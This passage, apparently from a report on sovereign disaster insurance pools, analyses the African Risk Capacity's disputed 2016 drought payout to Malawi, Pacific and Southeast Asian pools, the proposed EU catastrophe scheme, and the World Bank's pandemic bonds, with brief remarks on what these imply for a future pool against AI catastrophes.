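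ARC made its first payouts after the 2014 season, when Mauritania, Niger and Senegal received a total of $26 million. Two of the three payouts missed the target of reaching affected communities within 120 days. In some cases the government had not declared a disaster, partly because the word "drought" is politically sensitive, and so could not use its emergency purchasing rules. Some finance officials saw food in the markets soon after the harvest and didn't understand the hurry. e-Pact's *Annex D*, a set of interviews for an evaluation of ARC, found support for requiring plans, but also concern that the planning was often less effective than it should be.

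### From satellite rainfall to a payout

ARC's model is called Africa RiskView. For a drought policy on a crop like maize, it works in this order:

1. Satellites supply an estimate of rainfall for each ten-day period.
2. The model assumes that farmers sow once a ten-day period in the planting season brings enough rain.
3. For each ten days of the growing period, it compares the water available with the water the crop needs, and carries over some of any surplus in the soil. This produces an index of how far the season met the crop's needs.
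4. It compares the index in each district with a benchmark for a normal season. Districts that fall far enough short count as being in drought.
5. It uses data on household incomes and vulnerability to estimate how many people in those districts the drought affects.
6. It multiplies that number by a cost of helping one person, which was $42 in Malawi.

The result is a modelled response cost, an estimate of what feeding people would cost, whereas the Caribbean model estimates damage to buildings. If the modelled cost at the end of the season is above the attachment point, the policy pays a share of the excess, as in the Caribbean.

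A group of national experts chooses many of the inputs with ARC's help, and the government then signs a report accepting that the model describes its risk adequately. The government also decides how much risk to keep and how much cover to buy. Bavandi (2017), in *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis*, a World Bank technical note, lists the settings for Malawi alongside other values that he and ARC considered realistic:

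| Input | Setting for Malawi | Other realistic values |
|---|---|---|
| Time the maize takes to ripen | 120–140 days | 90 or 100 days |
| Rain that prompts farmers to sow | 20 mm in ten days | 20 mm, then 5 mm in each of the next two ten-day periods |
| Share of rain the crop can use | 95% | 75% |
| Water the soil can hold, per meter of depth | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| Benchmark for a normal season | Median of the last 5 years | Median of the last 10 or 15 years |

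None of these is an obviously foolish choice, and few finance ministers would have an opinion on any of them.

Malawian officials felt that they had less choice than this suggests. They told Jonathan Reeves of ActionAid, an anti-poverty charity, that they had wanted to use rain gauges but could only choose from three satellite datasets. They had also wanted separate cover for each region, because Malawi had once held a drought contract based on average national rainfall. It never paid out, because rain in one part of the country always offset drought in another. ARC says that someone raised the regional option but nobody discussed it thoroughly. Kenya did get separate cover for its drylands.

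### Malawi's drought

Malawi paid $4.7 million for a policy covering the 2015/16 season. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017) gives the fullest account of what followed. The attachment point was a modelled response cost of $58.58 million, equivalent to about 1.39 million people in need. Above that, the policy paid roughly 27 percent of the cost, up to $30 million. Officials said they entered the talks believing the World Bank would pay the premium, and felt it was too late to withdraw when they learned otherwise.

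The rains failed during a strong El Niño, and Malawi was already short of food after a bad harvest the year before. In April 2016 the president declared a national emergency. In May the government, working with UN agencies and charities, estimated that 6.5 million people, well over a third of the population, would need food aid. By July it put the cost of the response at $395 million and still needed $304 million of that.

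Africa RiskView estimated that 20,594 people were affected. At $42 each, the response would cost less than $1 million, so the policy paid nothing. The model also placed all of these people in two central districts, although the south was worst hit.

The government disputed the result. ARC first checked the rainfall data, which agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges, and found that the model had run correctly on its inputs. It then commissioned researchers at a university in Lilongwe to survey farming households. The researchers found that many farmers had switched to a hybrid maize that ripens in 90 days, while the model assumed a variety that takes 120 to 140. Reeves understood that hybrids made up about 60 percent of the crop. Fast-ripening maize does well in a good year, but if a dry spell comes when the plants most need water, they don't have time to recover when rain returns. With the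 corrected ripening time, the model's estimate rose from 20,594 people to about two million.

On November 14, African Risk Capacity (2016) announced a payout of $8.1 million. On the policy's terms, that implies a modelled response cost of about $88.6 million:

27% × ($88.6 million − $58.6 million) = $8.1 million

The payout was about 2 percent of the government's $395 million estimate. The insurer still could not release the money until ARC had approved the final spending plan, and Malawi received it in January 2017. The government had originally planned to receive it in May and start distributing food by August.

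### Arguments over the model

ActionAid called the policy an experiment that had failed Malawi. Reeves argued that it had left the country worse off, even though Malawi received $3.4 million more than it had paid, because the money came too late to do much good. ARC's own publicity supports his argument. In an overview of the scheme, African Risk Capacity (2015) claimed that a dollar of early help saves nearly $4.50 of spending once a crisis has developed. On that basis, the $8.1 million paid in January was worth about as much as $1.8 million would have been the previous May, which is less than the premium.

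He also argued that insurance would have been the wrong choice even if the model had worked. Malawi's policy was meant to pay about once every five years, and according to the 2013 study that helped launch ARC, a regular budget suits losses that frequent better than insurance does. Kramer and her colleagues, who view ARC much more favorably, agree that insurance should be kept for rarer and worse events. I find no good answer to this criticism in ARC's published defenses.

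ARC's reply to Reeves was that the economic case was well studied, and it pointed him to that same 2013 study.

The model also left out damage from earlier droughts and food prices, which hurt people who buy their maize. It used typical temperatures instead of the actual ones. Most of the previous five years had been dry, which lowered the five-year benchmark for a "normal" season, so only two districts fell below it in 2015/16. A run of droughts therefore makes a country less likely to be paid for the next one.

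In public, ARC said that the model was sound but the information fed into it was out of date. But in a private presentation that Reeves quotes, its staff described a "perfect storm" in which all the inaccuracies had pushed in the same direction, and called the sowing rule a risky assumption. An earlier ARC analysis had found that changing the type of maize in the model raised the number of people affected, but not by enough to trigger a payout. The household survey may explain why the later result was so different. Whether the model or its inputs were at fault matters little to a policyholder, because the payout depends on both.

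Bavandi's note shows roughly how much the inputs matter. ARC requested the review, which took five days of work between November 2016 and January 2017. He changed the inputs one at a time, then in realistic combinations, and recorded how far the modelled cost moved. He was testing the model's stability and did not check its results against real losses. For maize in Malawi, the most influential input was the ripening time. In years with large losses, the modelled cost averaged $78 million and stayed within about $50 million of its usual value two-thirds of the time.

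Applying the terms of Malawi's policy to that range shows what it means for a payout:

| Modelled response cost | Payout |
|---|---|
| $28 million | 0 |
| $78 million | about $5 million |
| $128 million | about $19 million |

So experts could choose different but defensible settings for the same drought and arrive at anything from nothing to $19 million. A third of the time, the spread would be even wider. Bavandi considered this fairly good for a model with so little data, since mature commercial models are off by at least 30 percent for rare events. He also found that two or three inputs caused most of the variation in each country he studied, so governments at least know where to concentrate their checks.

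### What reopening the result cost

Months after the drought, ARC issued Malawi an amended policy and paid out under it. ARC did not conclude that it owed Malawi money under the original policy. This was better than leaving the error in place, but it removed the main attraction of parametric insurance, which is that nobody has to argue about the payout.

Accounts of the dispute differ. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that ARC's staff had refused to review the decision, so the government took its case to the Board. In September, a Malawian newspaper quoted the finance minister as saying that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, about half the eventual payout. Reeves also heard that the World Bank had urged ARC to pay, to protect the reputation of climate insurance. ARC denied negotiating and said the parties had only agreed to change the crop in the policy, but it confirmed that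 it had no set procedure for reviewing a payout decision. Germany, one of ARC's two lenders, said publicly in early November that it did not want to set a precedent for negotiating payouts after the fact.

Without a procedure for disputes, a government's chances of a successful challenge depend on how much public attention it can attract. Journalists and charities took up Malawi's case from May 2016. A government with less press coverage, or a smaller gap between the model's estimate and the drought's actual effects, might have failed.

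Governments also have no reason to appeal a payout that was too generous. ARC calculated that if Malawi had held the same policy a year earlier, when 2.8 million people needed food aid, it would have received $15.6 million. It received about half as much the following year, when 6.7 million people needed aid. A pool that corrects only underpayments will pay out more than its premiums were set to cover.

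The pool also bears that cost largely alone, because reinsurers owe money only on the terms they agreed to. Kramer and colleagues report that when a drought occurred but neither the policies nor the reinsurance paid, ARC used its own capital, which is there to protect every member. Refusing to pay can also hurt the pool. A government that gets nothing from its insurer during a national emergency is unlikely to buy again, and neighboring governments will notice that it wasn't paid.

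The obvious remedy is to agree in advance who may ask for a review, by when, on what evidence, and which fund would pay if the appeal succeeds. Reeves wanted a separate fund for droughts that the model misses, as some insurance schemes for farmers have. Kramer and colleagues also urged ARC to find a way to pay for such cases without draining its reserves. ARC's published changes mostly aimed to prevent errors. It now reviews each insured country's settings every year, has a committee to check them, and allows several reference crops within one country. These steps are sensible but don't help once a dispute has begun.

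This problem would be harder for a pool covering AI catastrophes. ARC had more than 30 years of rainfall records for Malawi, and its model still failed because farmers had changed their seed over a few seasons. A model of AI losses would need data on which banks and hospitals depend on which systems, and those dependencies can change within months.

### Who stays and who pays

Malawi did not renew for the next season. Nor did Kenya, and the list of buyers kept changing, as Kramer and colleagues' data for the first five annual pools show:

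| Pool | Buyers | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2014/15) | 4 | Kenya, Mauritania, Niger, Senegal | – |
| Second | 7 | The Gambia, Malawi, Mali | – |
| Third | 6 | Burkina Faso | Kenya, Malawi |
| Fourth | 5 | – | Niger |
| Fifth | 3 | – | Mali, Mauritania |

Only Senegal bought cover in all five rounds. ARC had hoped to insure 30 countries by 2020. Madagascar, Mozambique and Zimbabwe had earned certificates by 2016, but none bought a policy in these rounds.

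ARC blames some of the turnover on changes of government. Some officials also expected to get back at least what they had paid in, according to the interviews in e-Pact's annex, and a few years without a payout would disappoint them. Price was also a factor, as members paid about $1.35 for each dollar of expected payout, compared with the $1.20 the 2013 study assumed.

Kramer and colleagues trace much of the extra cost to reinsurance. For 2015/16, ARC passed more than half of its $192 million of drought risk to reinsurers. They think it bought too much reinsurance, perhaps because its lenders wanted to be sure of getting their money back. Premiums paid to reinsurers could not build up ARC's own capital, which kept prices high. But there was a case for caution, because three of the first four members had a drought in the same year, and ARC paid out $26 million against $8 million in premiums.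 Later pools were even more concentrated in West Africa, where one failed rainy season can hit several members at once.

At first the states paid most of the premiums. ARC Ltd's chief executive said in 2015 that donors had covered only about 20 percent of the first year's total, and only indirectly. ARC initially thought that subsidizing premiums would make the scheme less sustainable, but by the time of an evaluation for FCDO, Britain's foreign and development ministry, it saw premium support as necessary for its survival. The African Development Bank has asked rich countries to pay the premiums. ActionAid objects that this would subsidize reinsurance companies, and would prefer the money to go to irrigation, welfare programs and better farming methods.

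The insurer's finances have since improved. Jain (2026), in *ARC Ltd. posts largest profit since inception in 2025 at $13.5m*, reported that premiums grew by 26 percent in 2025 to $48.6 million, and that ARC made nine payouts worth $21.4 million. Drought accounted for the largest share, followed closely by cyclones and by social protection and inclusive insurance. ARC also began selling flood insurance in 2025 and has worked on epidemic cover since 2016. But claims after reinsurance came to 92 percent of premiums, and expenses to another 12 percent. If both figures are shares of the same income, ARC lost a little on insurance, and its $13.5 million profit came from elsewhere, such as investments or grants.

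## Pools in the Pacific and Southeast Asia, and a proposed European scheme

In January 2013, the Marshall Islands, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tonga and Vanuatu began a pilot scheme to insure themselves against tropical cyclones, earthquakes and tsunamis. Japan paid all of the first season's premiums, whereas African governments at first paid most of their own.

The World Bank acted as go-between. It can't write insurance policies, so it signed a catastrophe swap with each government, a financial contract that works like a parametric policy, and passed the risk to reinsurers as a single portfolio. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion and Results Report* (2016), its own review of the pilot, gives these figures in millions of dollars:

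| Season | Total premiums | Share that donors paid | Most the pilot could have paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–October 2013 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 45 |
| 2013/14 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 68 |
| 2014/15 | 1.26 | 1.0 | 43 |

The Cook Islands joined for the second season and paid its premium of about $100,000 in full. The other members each contributed $20,000 that season and $40,000 the next, when their contributions covered 14 percent of their premiums.

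The members' combined cover was very small. If every member had suffered its worst insured disaster in 2014/15, the pilot would have paid $43 million, slightly less than the Caribbean pool paid Grenada's government for Hurricane Beryl.

The World Bank estimates that buying together still halved the price, partly because reinsurers hold a lot of Florida hurricane and Japanese earthquake risk and welcomed different risks. But the reinsurers took the portfolio only as a whole, so late paperwork from some governments delayed every member's cover by two months, into the cyclone season.

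The pilot paid out twice in its three seasons, for a total of $3.2 million. Tonga received $1.27 million after Cyclone Ian in January 2014, more than its contingency budget for the previous year. Vanuatu received the rest after Cyclone Pam. Within a week, the model estimated Pam's damage at $182 million, close to the $220 million that assessors on the ground reported a month later. Africa RiskView's estimate for Malawi was much less accurate.

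The World Bank concluded that the pilot had shown market insurance to be viable for these states. The pilot did show that reinsurers would sell the cover, but it was much weaker evidence that governments would buy it at full price, since most of them paid no more than a seventh of the price. The World Bank conceded that paying the premiums "remains a challenge".

### Why Solomon Islands left

Solomon Islands dropped out in 2014, after two disasters for which it received nothing.

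The first was a magnitude 8.0 earthquake near the remote Santa Cruz islands in February 2013. It caused a tsunami and killed people, but it struck far from the capital and most of the country's buildings, so the damage was too low for a payout. The government's main expense was getting help to such a distant place, which a model of building damage would not include.

The second was a flood in the capital, Honiara, and on several islands in early April 2014. More than 700 millimeters of rain fell in four days. The flood killed 22 people, drove about 10,000 from their homes and caused losses of $107.8 million, or 9.2 percent of GDP. The policy covered only storms that the Joint Typhoon Warning Center, a US military forecasting office, had classed as tropical cyclones. It did not cover this storm because it was a tropical depression, which has weaker winds.

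The World Bank's review says in one passage that neither event caused major losses, but a few pages later it gives the figure of 9.2 percent of GDP. A separate rainfall policy like the Caribbean pool's might have filled the gap in cover, but the Pacific pilot had none.

Over two seasons, Solomon Islands had paid $20,000 from its own budget and donors had paid about $600,000 on its behalf, so money can't explain its departure. Samoa, the Marshall Islands and the Cook Islands also received no payouts, but all three renewed, even though the Cook Islands was paying full price. Unlike them, Solomon Islands had suffered two disasters in fourteen months while insured, and its ministers had no payout to show for either. Malawi left the African pool too, even though its late payout exceeded its premium. These few cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a pool can survive years without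 payouts more easily than one highly visible disaster that its policies miss, a problem that premium subsidies do little to solve.

Pacific ministers decided in 2015 to replace the pilot with their own insurer, and the Pacific Catastrophe Risk Insurance Company (PCRIC) followed in 2016. Solomon Islands had joined by April 2026, when PCRIC paid its government $500,000 after Cyclone Maila damaged three provinces. The government announced the payout in *Solomon Islands Receives USD 500,000 PCRIC Payout Cyclone Maila assistance*.

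PCRIC's payouts remain small. Cyclone Xavier passed through the Cook Islands as a Category 5 storm on about November 18, 2026 (Ledua, 2026, *TC Xavier hits Cooks as Category 5 cyclone*). Nine days later, *Cook Islands captive PCRIC pays US$460,000 after Cyclone Xavier* (Hayes, 2026) reported that PCRIC had paid the government $460,000 toward recovery in the northern outer islands. The payment was impressively fast, but it would cover boats, fuel and supplies, not the rebuilding of many houses.

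Donors also remain central to Pacific insurance. In late November 2026, the Asian Development Bank and Japan backed a $6 million drought insurance pilot for the Federated States of Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Naoero (Nauru) (Willard, 2026, *ADB and Japan back $6m Pacific parametric drought insurance pilot*).

### Rich and poor members in Southeast Asia

Drawing on the Solomon Islands case, the World Bank suggested that a policy might also pay on something less objective than a measurement, such as the government's own declaration of a disaster. It doubted that reinsurers would accept this soon, and thought such payouts would need their own regional fund. The doubt is reasonable, because a government can't control wind speed but does decide whether to declare a disaster, so an insurer that pays on declarations has to trust the government making them.

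The World Bank's *Sovereign catastrophe risk pools* lists the Southeast Asia Disaster Risk Insurance Facility (SEADRIF) as the newest of four pools that together covered about 40 countries, and describes its first product as flood cover based on new satellite technology. That policy, for Laos, combined a measured flood trigger with other ways to release money, so the government could still receive something if the measurements missed a flood. A pool can afford this if it keeps the flexible part small and funds it without reinsurance. The measured part can then be larger, because reinsurers will take it on. Under such a policy, Solomon Islands might have received something for the 2014 flood.

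SEADRIF's membership is also unusual. Japan and Singapore belong to it alongside Laos, though neither needs a payout of a few million dollars after a flood. Singapore hosts the insurer and Japan has helped to fund it, so in practice they are sponsors, much as Britain and Germany are in the African pool.

A government needs a pool when a plausible disaster is large compared with its budget and its ability to borrow. Very few natural disasters are that large for a big, rich state. But wealth per head does not determine whether a state sponsors a pool or buys from one. The Cayman Islands are rich but have been in the Caribbean pool since it began, because one hurricane can cost them more than their economy produces in a year.

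### The European proposal

The European Union offers the best test of whether rich states will pool catastrophe risk. Its members already share a budget, a court and a body of insurance law, and several are small. Natural catastrophes caused about €900 billion of direct losses in the EU between 1981 and 2023, a fifth of them from 2021 to 2023. Insurers covered only about a quarter of the losses from extreme weather.

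EU governments do share some of these costs through the EU Solidarity Fund, which dates from 2002. By 2024 it had paid out €8.6 billion for 130 disasters, most of them natural. For a major disaster, it pays 2.5 percent of the damage up to a threshold and 6 percent of the damage above it. The threshold is €3 billion or 0.6 percent of national income, whichever is lower. A €10 billion flood in a large country would therefore produce

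2.5% × €3 billion + 6% × €7 billion = €495 million,

or about 5 percent of the damage. The fund's whole budget for 2024 was just over €1.1 billion, so a third flood of that size in the same year would have found it almost empty. After the floods of 2024 in central and eastern Europe, the European Commission proposed taking €18 billion from money that the EU sets aside to help its poorer regions catch up.

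The European Central Bank (ECB) and EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, proposed something larger and more orderly in *Towards a European system for natural catastrophe risk management* (2024). Their scheme has two parts, and either could exist without the other:

| | Reinsurance scheme | Fund for public rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Insurers, reinsurers and national disaster schemes that choose to | Every EU government |
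| Who pays | Those who buy the cover, through premiums based on their risk | Governments, with contributions adjusted for risk |
| What it pays for | The most extreme insured losses of households and businesses | Roads, bridges and other public infrastructure that is inefficient to insure privately |
| How it encourages prevention | Lower premiums for lower risk | Payouts depend on prevention plans agreed beforehand |
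| Share of losses | Set in the reinsurance contract | No more than half |

The reinsurer would be a public, non-profit body. It could fund itself entirely from premiums, and it might sell catastrophe bonds to pass some of its risk to investors. The fund would extend the Solidarity Fund and give more weight to prevention. A government's contribution would depend on its country's location, what it has done to reduce damage, and whether it has got more households and firms to buy insurance. A government that had allowed building on flood plains would pay more into the fund and might receive less from it.

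Like the African pool, the European fund would require a country to have a plan before it receives any money, but the plan would cover how to reduce damage rather than how to spend the payout. This is the better defense against moral hazard, though EU officials would have to assess 27 national plans and be willing to refuse money to a flooded country.

### What Europeans would save by pooling

The ECB and EIOPA estimated the gain from pooling flood risk across twelve European countries. They used the *1-in-200-year loss*, the loss with a 0.5 percent chance of being exceeded in a given year. EU law requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year that bad. The twelve countries seldom have their worst floods in the same year, so their combined 1-in-200-year loss was about 40 percent lower than the sum of their separate figures.

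Pooling lowers only the cost of holding capital. It does not prevent floods, so the average yearly loss stays the same. The ECB and EIOPA therefore put the saving on premiums at 26 percent rather than 40. They also said that policyholders would not see the full 26 percent, because large insurers already spread their risks across several countries.

A later estimate of the savings is higher. In *Sharing the risk* (2026), staff of EIOPA and the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund, calculated that pooling several kinds of disaster across the EU could cut the capital needed by up to 67 percent compared with separate national schemes. That figure is a maximum, and the comparison assumes that countries would otherwise insure themselves in complete isolation, which few now do.

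Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade association, criticized this reasoning in June 2026. It pointed out that eight of Europe's ten largest weather disasters between 2016 and 2025 struck three or more countries, so the worst losses tend to hit several countries at once. It added that global reinsurers already balance European storms against risks in other regions and hemispheres, such as earthquakes in Chile or cyclones in Australia, which a purely European pool could not do.

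The second argument is stronger than the first. A storm can cross five countries and do most of its damage in one, so the number of countries hit is a poor measure of how closely their losses move together. The flood estimate also already measures the effect in very bad years. But a European pool should be compared with the reinsurance its members can buy today, and neither official paper shows how much cheaper the pool would be.

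Insurance Europe also denies that Europe is short of insurance capacity. It cites a record $760–805 billion of global reinsurance capital in 2025 and attributes the low level of cover to people not buying insurance, sometimes because they expect the government to rescue them. Its members have an interest in making this argument because they would have to compete with a public reinsurer. The EIOPA and ESM staff nonetheless agree that weak demand is often a major cause, though they left it outside their study. Cheaper reinsurance would do little to raise demand among homeowners who have never considered buying flood cover.

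Voluntary membership may also raise premiums, because insurers with the most dangerous risks have the most to gain from joining and the others may stay away, leaving the pool with more expensive risks. Charging each member for its own risk reduces this problem if the pool can measure that risk accurately.

The federation of European corporate risk managers, who buy insurance for their companies, was more supportive and endorsed the reinsurance scheme with conditions in May 2025, according to *FERMA Backs EU Natural Catastrophe Reinsurance Plan with Key Caveats* (2025).

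### Why cheap borrowing weakens the case

Small countries have more reason than large ones to want a European fund. In August 2023, floods did €9.9 billion of damage in Slovenia, equal to 16 percent of its GDP. The same loss would be about a quarter of one percent of GDP in Germany, which could borrow the money within days at a low interest rate. For Germany, joining would mostly mean promising to help others. The United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based, have even larger economies.

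The ECB and EIOPA suggested that the fund might borrow against guarantees from its members, which would also draw it into an older dispute over joint EU borrowing. In July 2025, Blenkinsop and Martinez of Reuters reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden opposed such borrowing and that Denmark was skeptical. Their ministers were discussing the EU's finances in general, not disasters, but a disaster fund that borrows would need the support of those same governments. The legal route for the reinsurer is also difficult, because the treaty article that the ECB and EIOPA propose to use requires every government to agree.

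The 2026 design by EIOPA and ESM staff seems better suited to these objections. It keeps the insurance pool and adds a backstop of €10 billion to €65 billion for losses that the pool can't pay. A public body would borrow cheaply on the markets and lend the money to the pool. The pool's members would repay all of it, with costs, over a long period, so taxpayers would lose nothing if everything went to plan.

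Lending to the pool is a sensible use of a rich state's good credit, but it transfers much less risk than a grant or an insurance payout would. A loan spreads the cost of a disaster over time, and the pool's members still bear it, mostly through higher premiums. Insurance Europe complained that the design sets no repayment schedule, so nobody can tell how much future policyholders would pay for past disasters. The promise that taxpayers lose nothing depends on the pool surviving to repay the loan, which is least certain after the kind of catastrophe the loan is meant for.

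Neither the reinsurer nor the new fund existed by December 2026. The ECB and EIOPA had offered their plan as a basis for discussion, and the EIOPA and ESM staff said that theirs was not a new policy proposal. In September, after a summer of heat waves and wildfires, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen complained that "national budgets become the insurer of last resort" far too often. She proposed a "climate insurance alliance" of insurers, investors, experts and regulators, which would try to get more people insured and encourage prevention (Ainger, 2026, *EU Plans Climate Insurance Pact After Hot ‘Summer of Truth’*). The alliance could eventually lead to a pool, but it would not itself commit any government to paying for flood damage in another country.

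## Insurance against epidemics: the World Bank facility and its African successor

Rich governments have paid before to insure other countries against epidemics. In 2017 the World Bank bought insurance for its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), which was meant to send money to the world's poorest countries when a dangerous virus began to spread among them. Donor governments paid the premiums.

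The PEF is a closer precedent for an AI pool than any of the weather pools. An epidemic spreads from country to country, and how far it spreads depends on how people and governments respond. The same would be true of an engineered pathogen, or of an AI system breaking into one network after another. An epidemic's toll is also harder for outsiders to verify than rainfall, which satellites can measure without a government's cooperation. Ebola death counts, for example, come mostly from health ministries.

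The World Bank designed the facility after the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people. *The devil’s in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that, so a small amount of early funding could have saved a great deal later. *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (Insurance Journal, 2020) quotes Jim Yong Kim, a doctor who was then the World Bank's president, as saying in 2017 that when Ebola returned, "with the first case, we have a bunch of cash" to stop it.

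### Two windows

The PEF kept its money in two "windows". The cash window was a reserve that donors filled, starting with €50 million from Germany. A steering body could release this money within days for outbreaks that the insurance did not cover. Haiti and Liberia represented the countries that might need the money on that body, but only the donors (Australia, Germany and Japan) could vote.

The insurance window could pay up to $425 million over three years, and only if an outbreak met conditions set in advance. Part of the cover came from catastrophe bonds and the rest from swaps, on the same conditions. Both came in two classes. The terms below are from the World Bank (2017) and from Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, which also gives the odds that the modelling firm AIR Worldwide calculated:

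| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Ebola and Marburg, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Bond interest above the benchmark rate | 6.5% a year | 11.1% a year |
| Modelled chance of paying something | 4.92% a year | 9.44% a year |
| Modelled average loss to investors | 3.57% a year | 7.74% a year |

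The most the insurance could pay therefore depended on the disease. Flu could draw on Class A alone, so the ceiling was $275 million. Ebola could draw only on Class B, with a ceiling of $150 million. A coronavirus could take all of Class B but only 16.67 percent of Class A:

16.67% × $275 million + $150 million = $195.84 million

Interest of 11 percent above the benchmark was ordinary for a catastrophe bond, although it sounds high and critics later emphasized it. If AIR's model was right, the donors paid less than $2 for each dollar of expected payout on either class, while Jamaica pays about $2.70 on its hurricane bond. Investors liked the terms well enough that the World Bank could lower the interest rate before the sale closed. Pension funds bought 42 percent of the Class B bonds.

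### What had to happen before the insurance paid

AIR also decided whether an outbreak qualified, using figures that governments reported to WHO. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, and an outbreak had to meet all of them at once:

1. At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
2. At least 250 people had died in countries that borrow from the World Bank. For Class A the threshold was 2,500 deaths, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*.
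3. The running total of cases had reached 250.
4. At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
5. Confirmed cases made up more than 20 percent of all reported cases.
6. The number of cases in borrowing countries was growing exponentially. AIR tested this by comparing one week's figures with the next week's, and reported three days after the second week ended.

A flu payout required 5,000 confirmed infections within 42 days. The Ebola payout rose with the death toll, starting at 30 percent of Class B, or $45 million, once 250 people had died.

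The growth test required two weeks of data after the 12-week wait, so a coronavirus payout could come after 14 weeks at the earliest. Only the other window could have provided the cash "with the first case" that Kim described.

The second and sixth conditions also covered too many countries. Their totals included all of the World Bank's borrowers, even middle-income countries as large as China, but only the poorest borrowers could receive money. A rise or fall in the number of cases in China could therefore determine whether Haiti was paid.

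There were reasons for most of this. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) suggests that the growth test was there to show that an epidemic was still getting worse and the money would still be needed when it arrived. Investors who had only looked at property damage also wanted hard proof of an unfamiliar kind of disaster, and some asked whether a body carried across a border would count toward the 20 deaths required in the second country. The resulting prospectus was 386 pages long.

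Reliance on reported figures was another problem. Poor countries often lack the laboratories to confirm cases, so those that most need the money may find it hardest to prove that they qualify. Governments also have reasons not to report outbreaks. South Africa suffered for being the first country to report the omicron variant of COVID-19.

### Ebola in Congo

Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. By December, confirmed deaths had passed the threshold for paying out the first $45 million. The following June, the toll was nearly 1,400, which met the death threshold for 60 percent of Class B, or $90 million. The virus had also reached Uganda by then.

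The insurance paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic in Congo because the contract required 20 deaths in a second country. Almost 2,300 people died before the epidemic ended in 2020, nearly all of them in Congo. Four died in Uganda, all members of a family who had crossed the border for treatment. Congo would have come closer to a payout if Uganda had contained its cases less well.

The cash window, a discretionary fund with no investors or payout formulas, did better than the insurance. It gave $11.4 million for a smaller Congolese outbreak earlier in 2018 and $50 million for this one in 2019, slightly more than the insurance would have paid at 250 deaths. The money went to WHO and UNICEF at the government's request.

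Madhav and her colleagues point out that the World Bank designed the insurance for epidemics that spread across several countries, and they think critics should have challenged that choice rather than the trigger. They are right about the contract, but early payment is meant to stop an outbreak before it takes hold in a second country, and a policy that waits for 20 deaths there pays too late to do that.

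The PEF also refused money to neighboring countries that had no cases yet, so Uganda could not have used it to prepare as the outbreak approached its border. Zhu, whose analysis Tacheva and colleagues draw on, calls this restriction "medically ineffective" because screening travelers and preparing hospitals are cheap and work best before the virus arrives.

### COVID-19

COVID-19 was the kind of event the insurance was for, and it still took three and a half months to qualify:

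| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | China told WHO of the outbreak, which started the 12-week wait |
| February 25, 2020 | WHO's count reached 2,700 deaths, almost all in China |
| February 27 | Iran reported 26 deaths, enough for a second country |
| March 11 | WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic |
| March 24 | The 12-week wait ended |
| April 9 | AIR's first growth test had failed, Artemis reported |
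| April 16 | AIR's second report found that the growth condition had been satisfied from March 31 |
| April 27 | The steering body divided the money among 64 countries |
| September 30 | The last of the money had reached them |

By the end of February, the virus had met the facility's conditions for deaths and geographic spread. The waiting period took up most of the next four weeks, and the growth test took another three. Artemis thought the first growth test might have failed because a steep fall in cases in China hid the rise elsewhere. The index had serious basis risk, because it could not detect growth in COVID-19 in early April 2020.

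The facility paid out the maximum, $195.84 million. Bondholders lost $132.5 million of this, and the swaps supplied the rest. Each country received a grant of between $1 million and $15 million, with an average of about $3 million, for things such as protective equipment and tests.

The World Bank notes that when the outbreak met the last condition, on March 31, the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the world's total. On this view, the payout was triggered early for the people it was meant to help. That is partly right, although countries that test few people also report few cases. By April 24 the count had risen more than sevenfold, to 35,195, as Artemis reported. Meanwhile, AIR waited for its data and the steering body decided on the shares, and no country had yet received any money.

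The facility had to divide its money among countries, a problem that single-country policies don't have. The operations manual based each country's share on population and on cases reported by March 31, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing*. That would have shortchanged most African countries, where the virus arrived later. The steering body instead included countries that had reported cases by April 22, and gave extra weight to fragile states. This was sensible, but it meant that no finance minister could have known beforehand what the cover was worth to their country. Any pool that faces a common shock has to share too little money among many claimants, and it is better to agree on how before anyone knows who will be hit hardest.

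### Whether the insurance was worth buying

Olga Jonas, an economist who worked at the World Bank for more than three decades, had criticized the scheme well before COVID-19. She argued that the triggers had to be late and complicated because investors would buy the bonds only if a payout was unlikely. Lawrence Summers, once the World Bank's chief economist, called the PEF "an embarrassing mistake" and, in an email, compared it to insuring his toaster. Susan Erikson, a professor of health science, raised a moral objection in *Global health futures?* (2019), where she worried about aid that depends on giving investors a chance to make money from epidemics.

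The facility's finances turned out better than critics had expected. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the insurance paid out $195.84 million. Bondholders earned $96 million in interest but lost $132.5 million of principal, for a net loss of $36.5 million. However, one favorable outcome doesn't show that the price was right. Based on AIR's estimated odds, donors should have expected to lose money, as buyers of insurance normally do.

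Jonas's better argument was that the buyers did not need insurance at all. Germany and Japan can borrow hundreds of millions of dollars in an afternoon. The World Bank already had billions it could direct to emergencies, and it planned to spend $160 billion on COVID-19 over 15 months, more than 800 times what the insurance paid. "If a government can borrow then it should borrow first," she said. She would have spent the premiums on disease surveillance and public health services. *Pandemic bonds* (Jonas, 2019) cites World Bank analyses that put the returns on such spending in poor countries at 25 to 88 percent a year.

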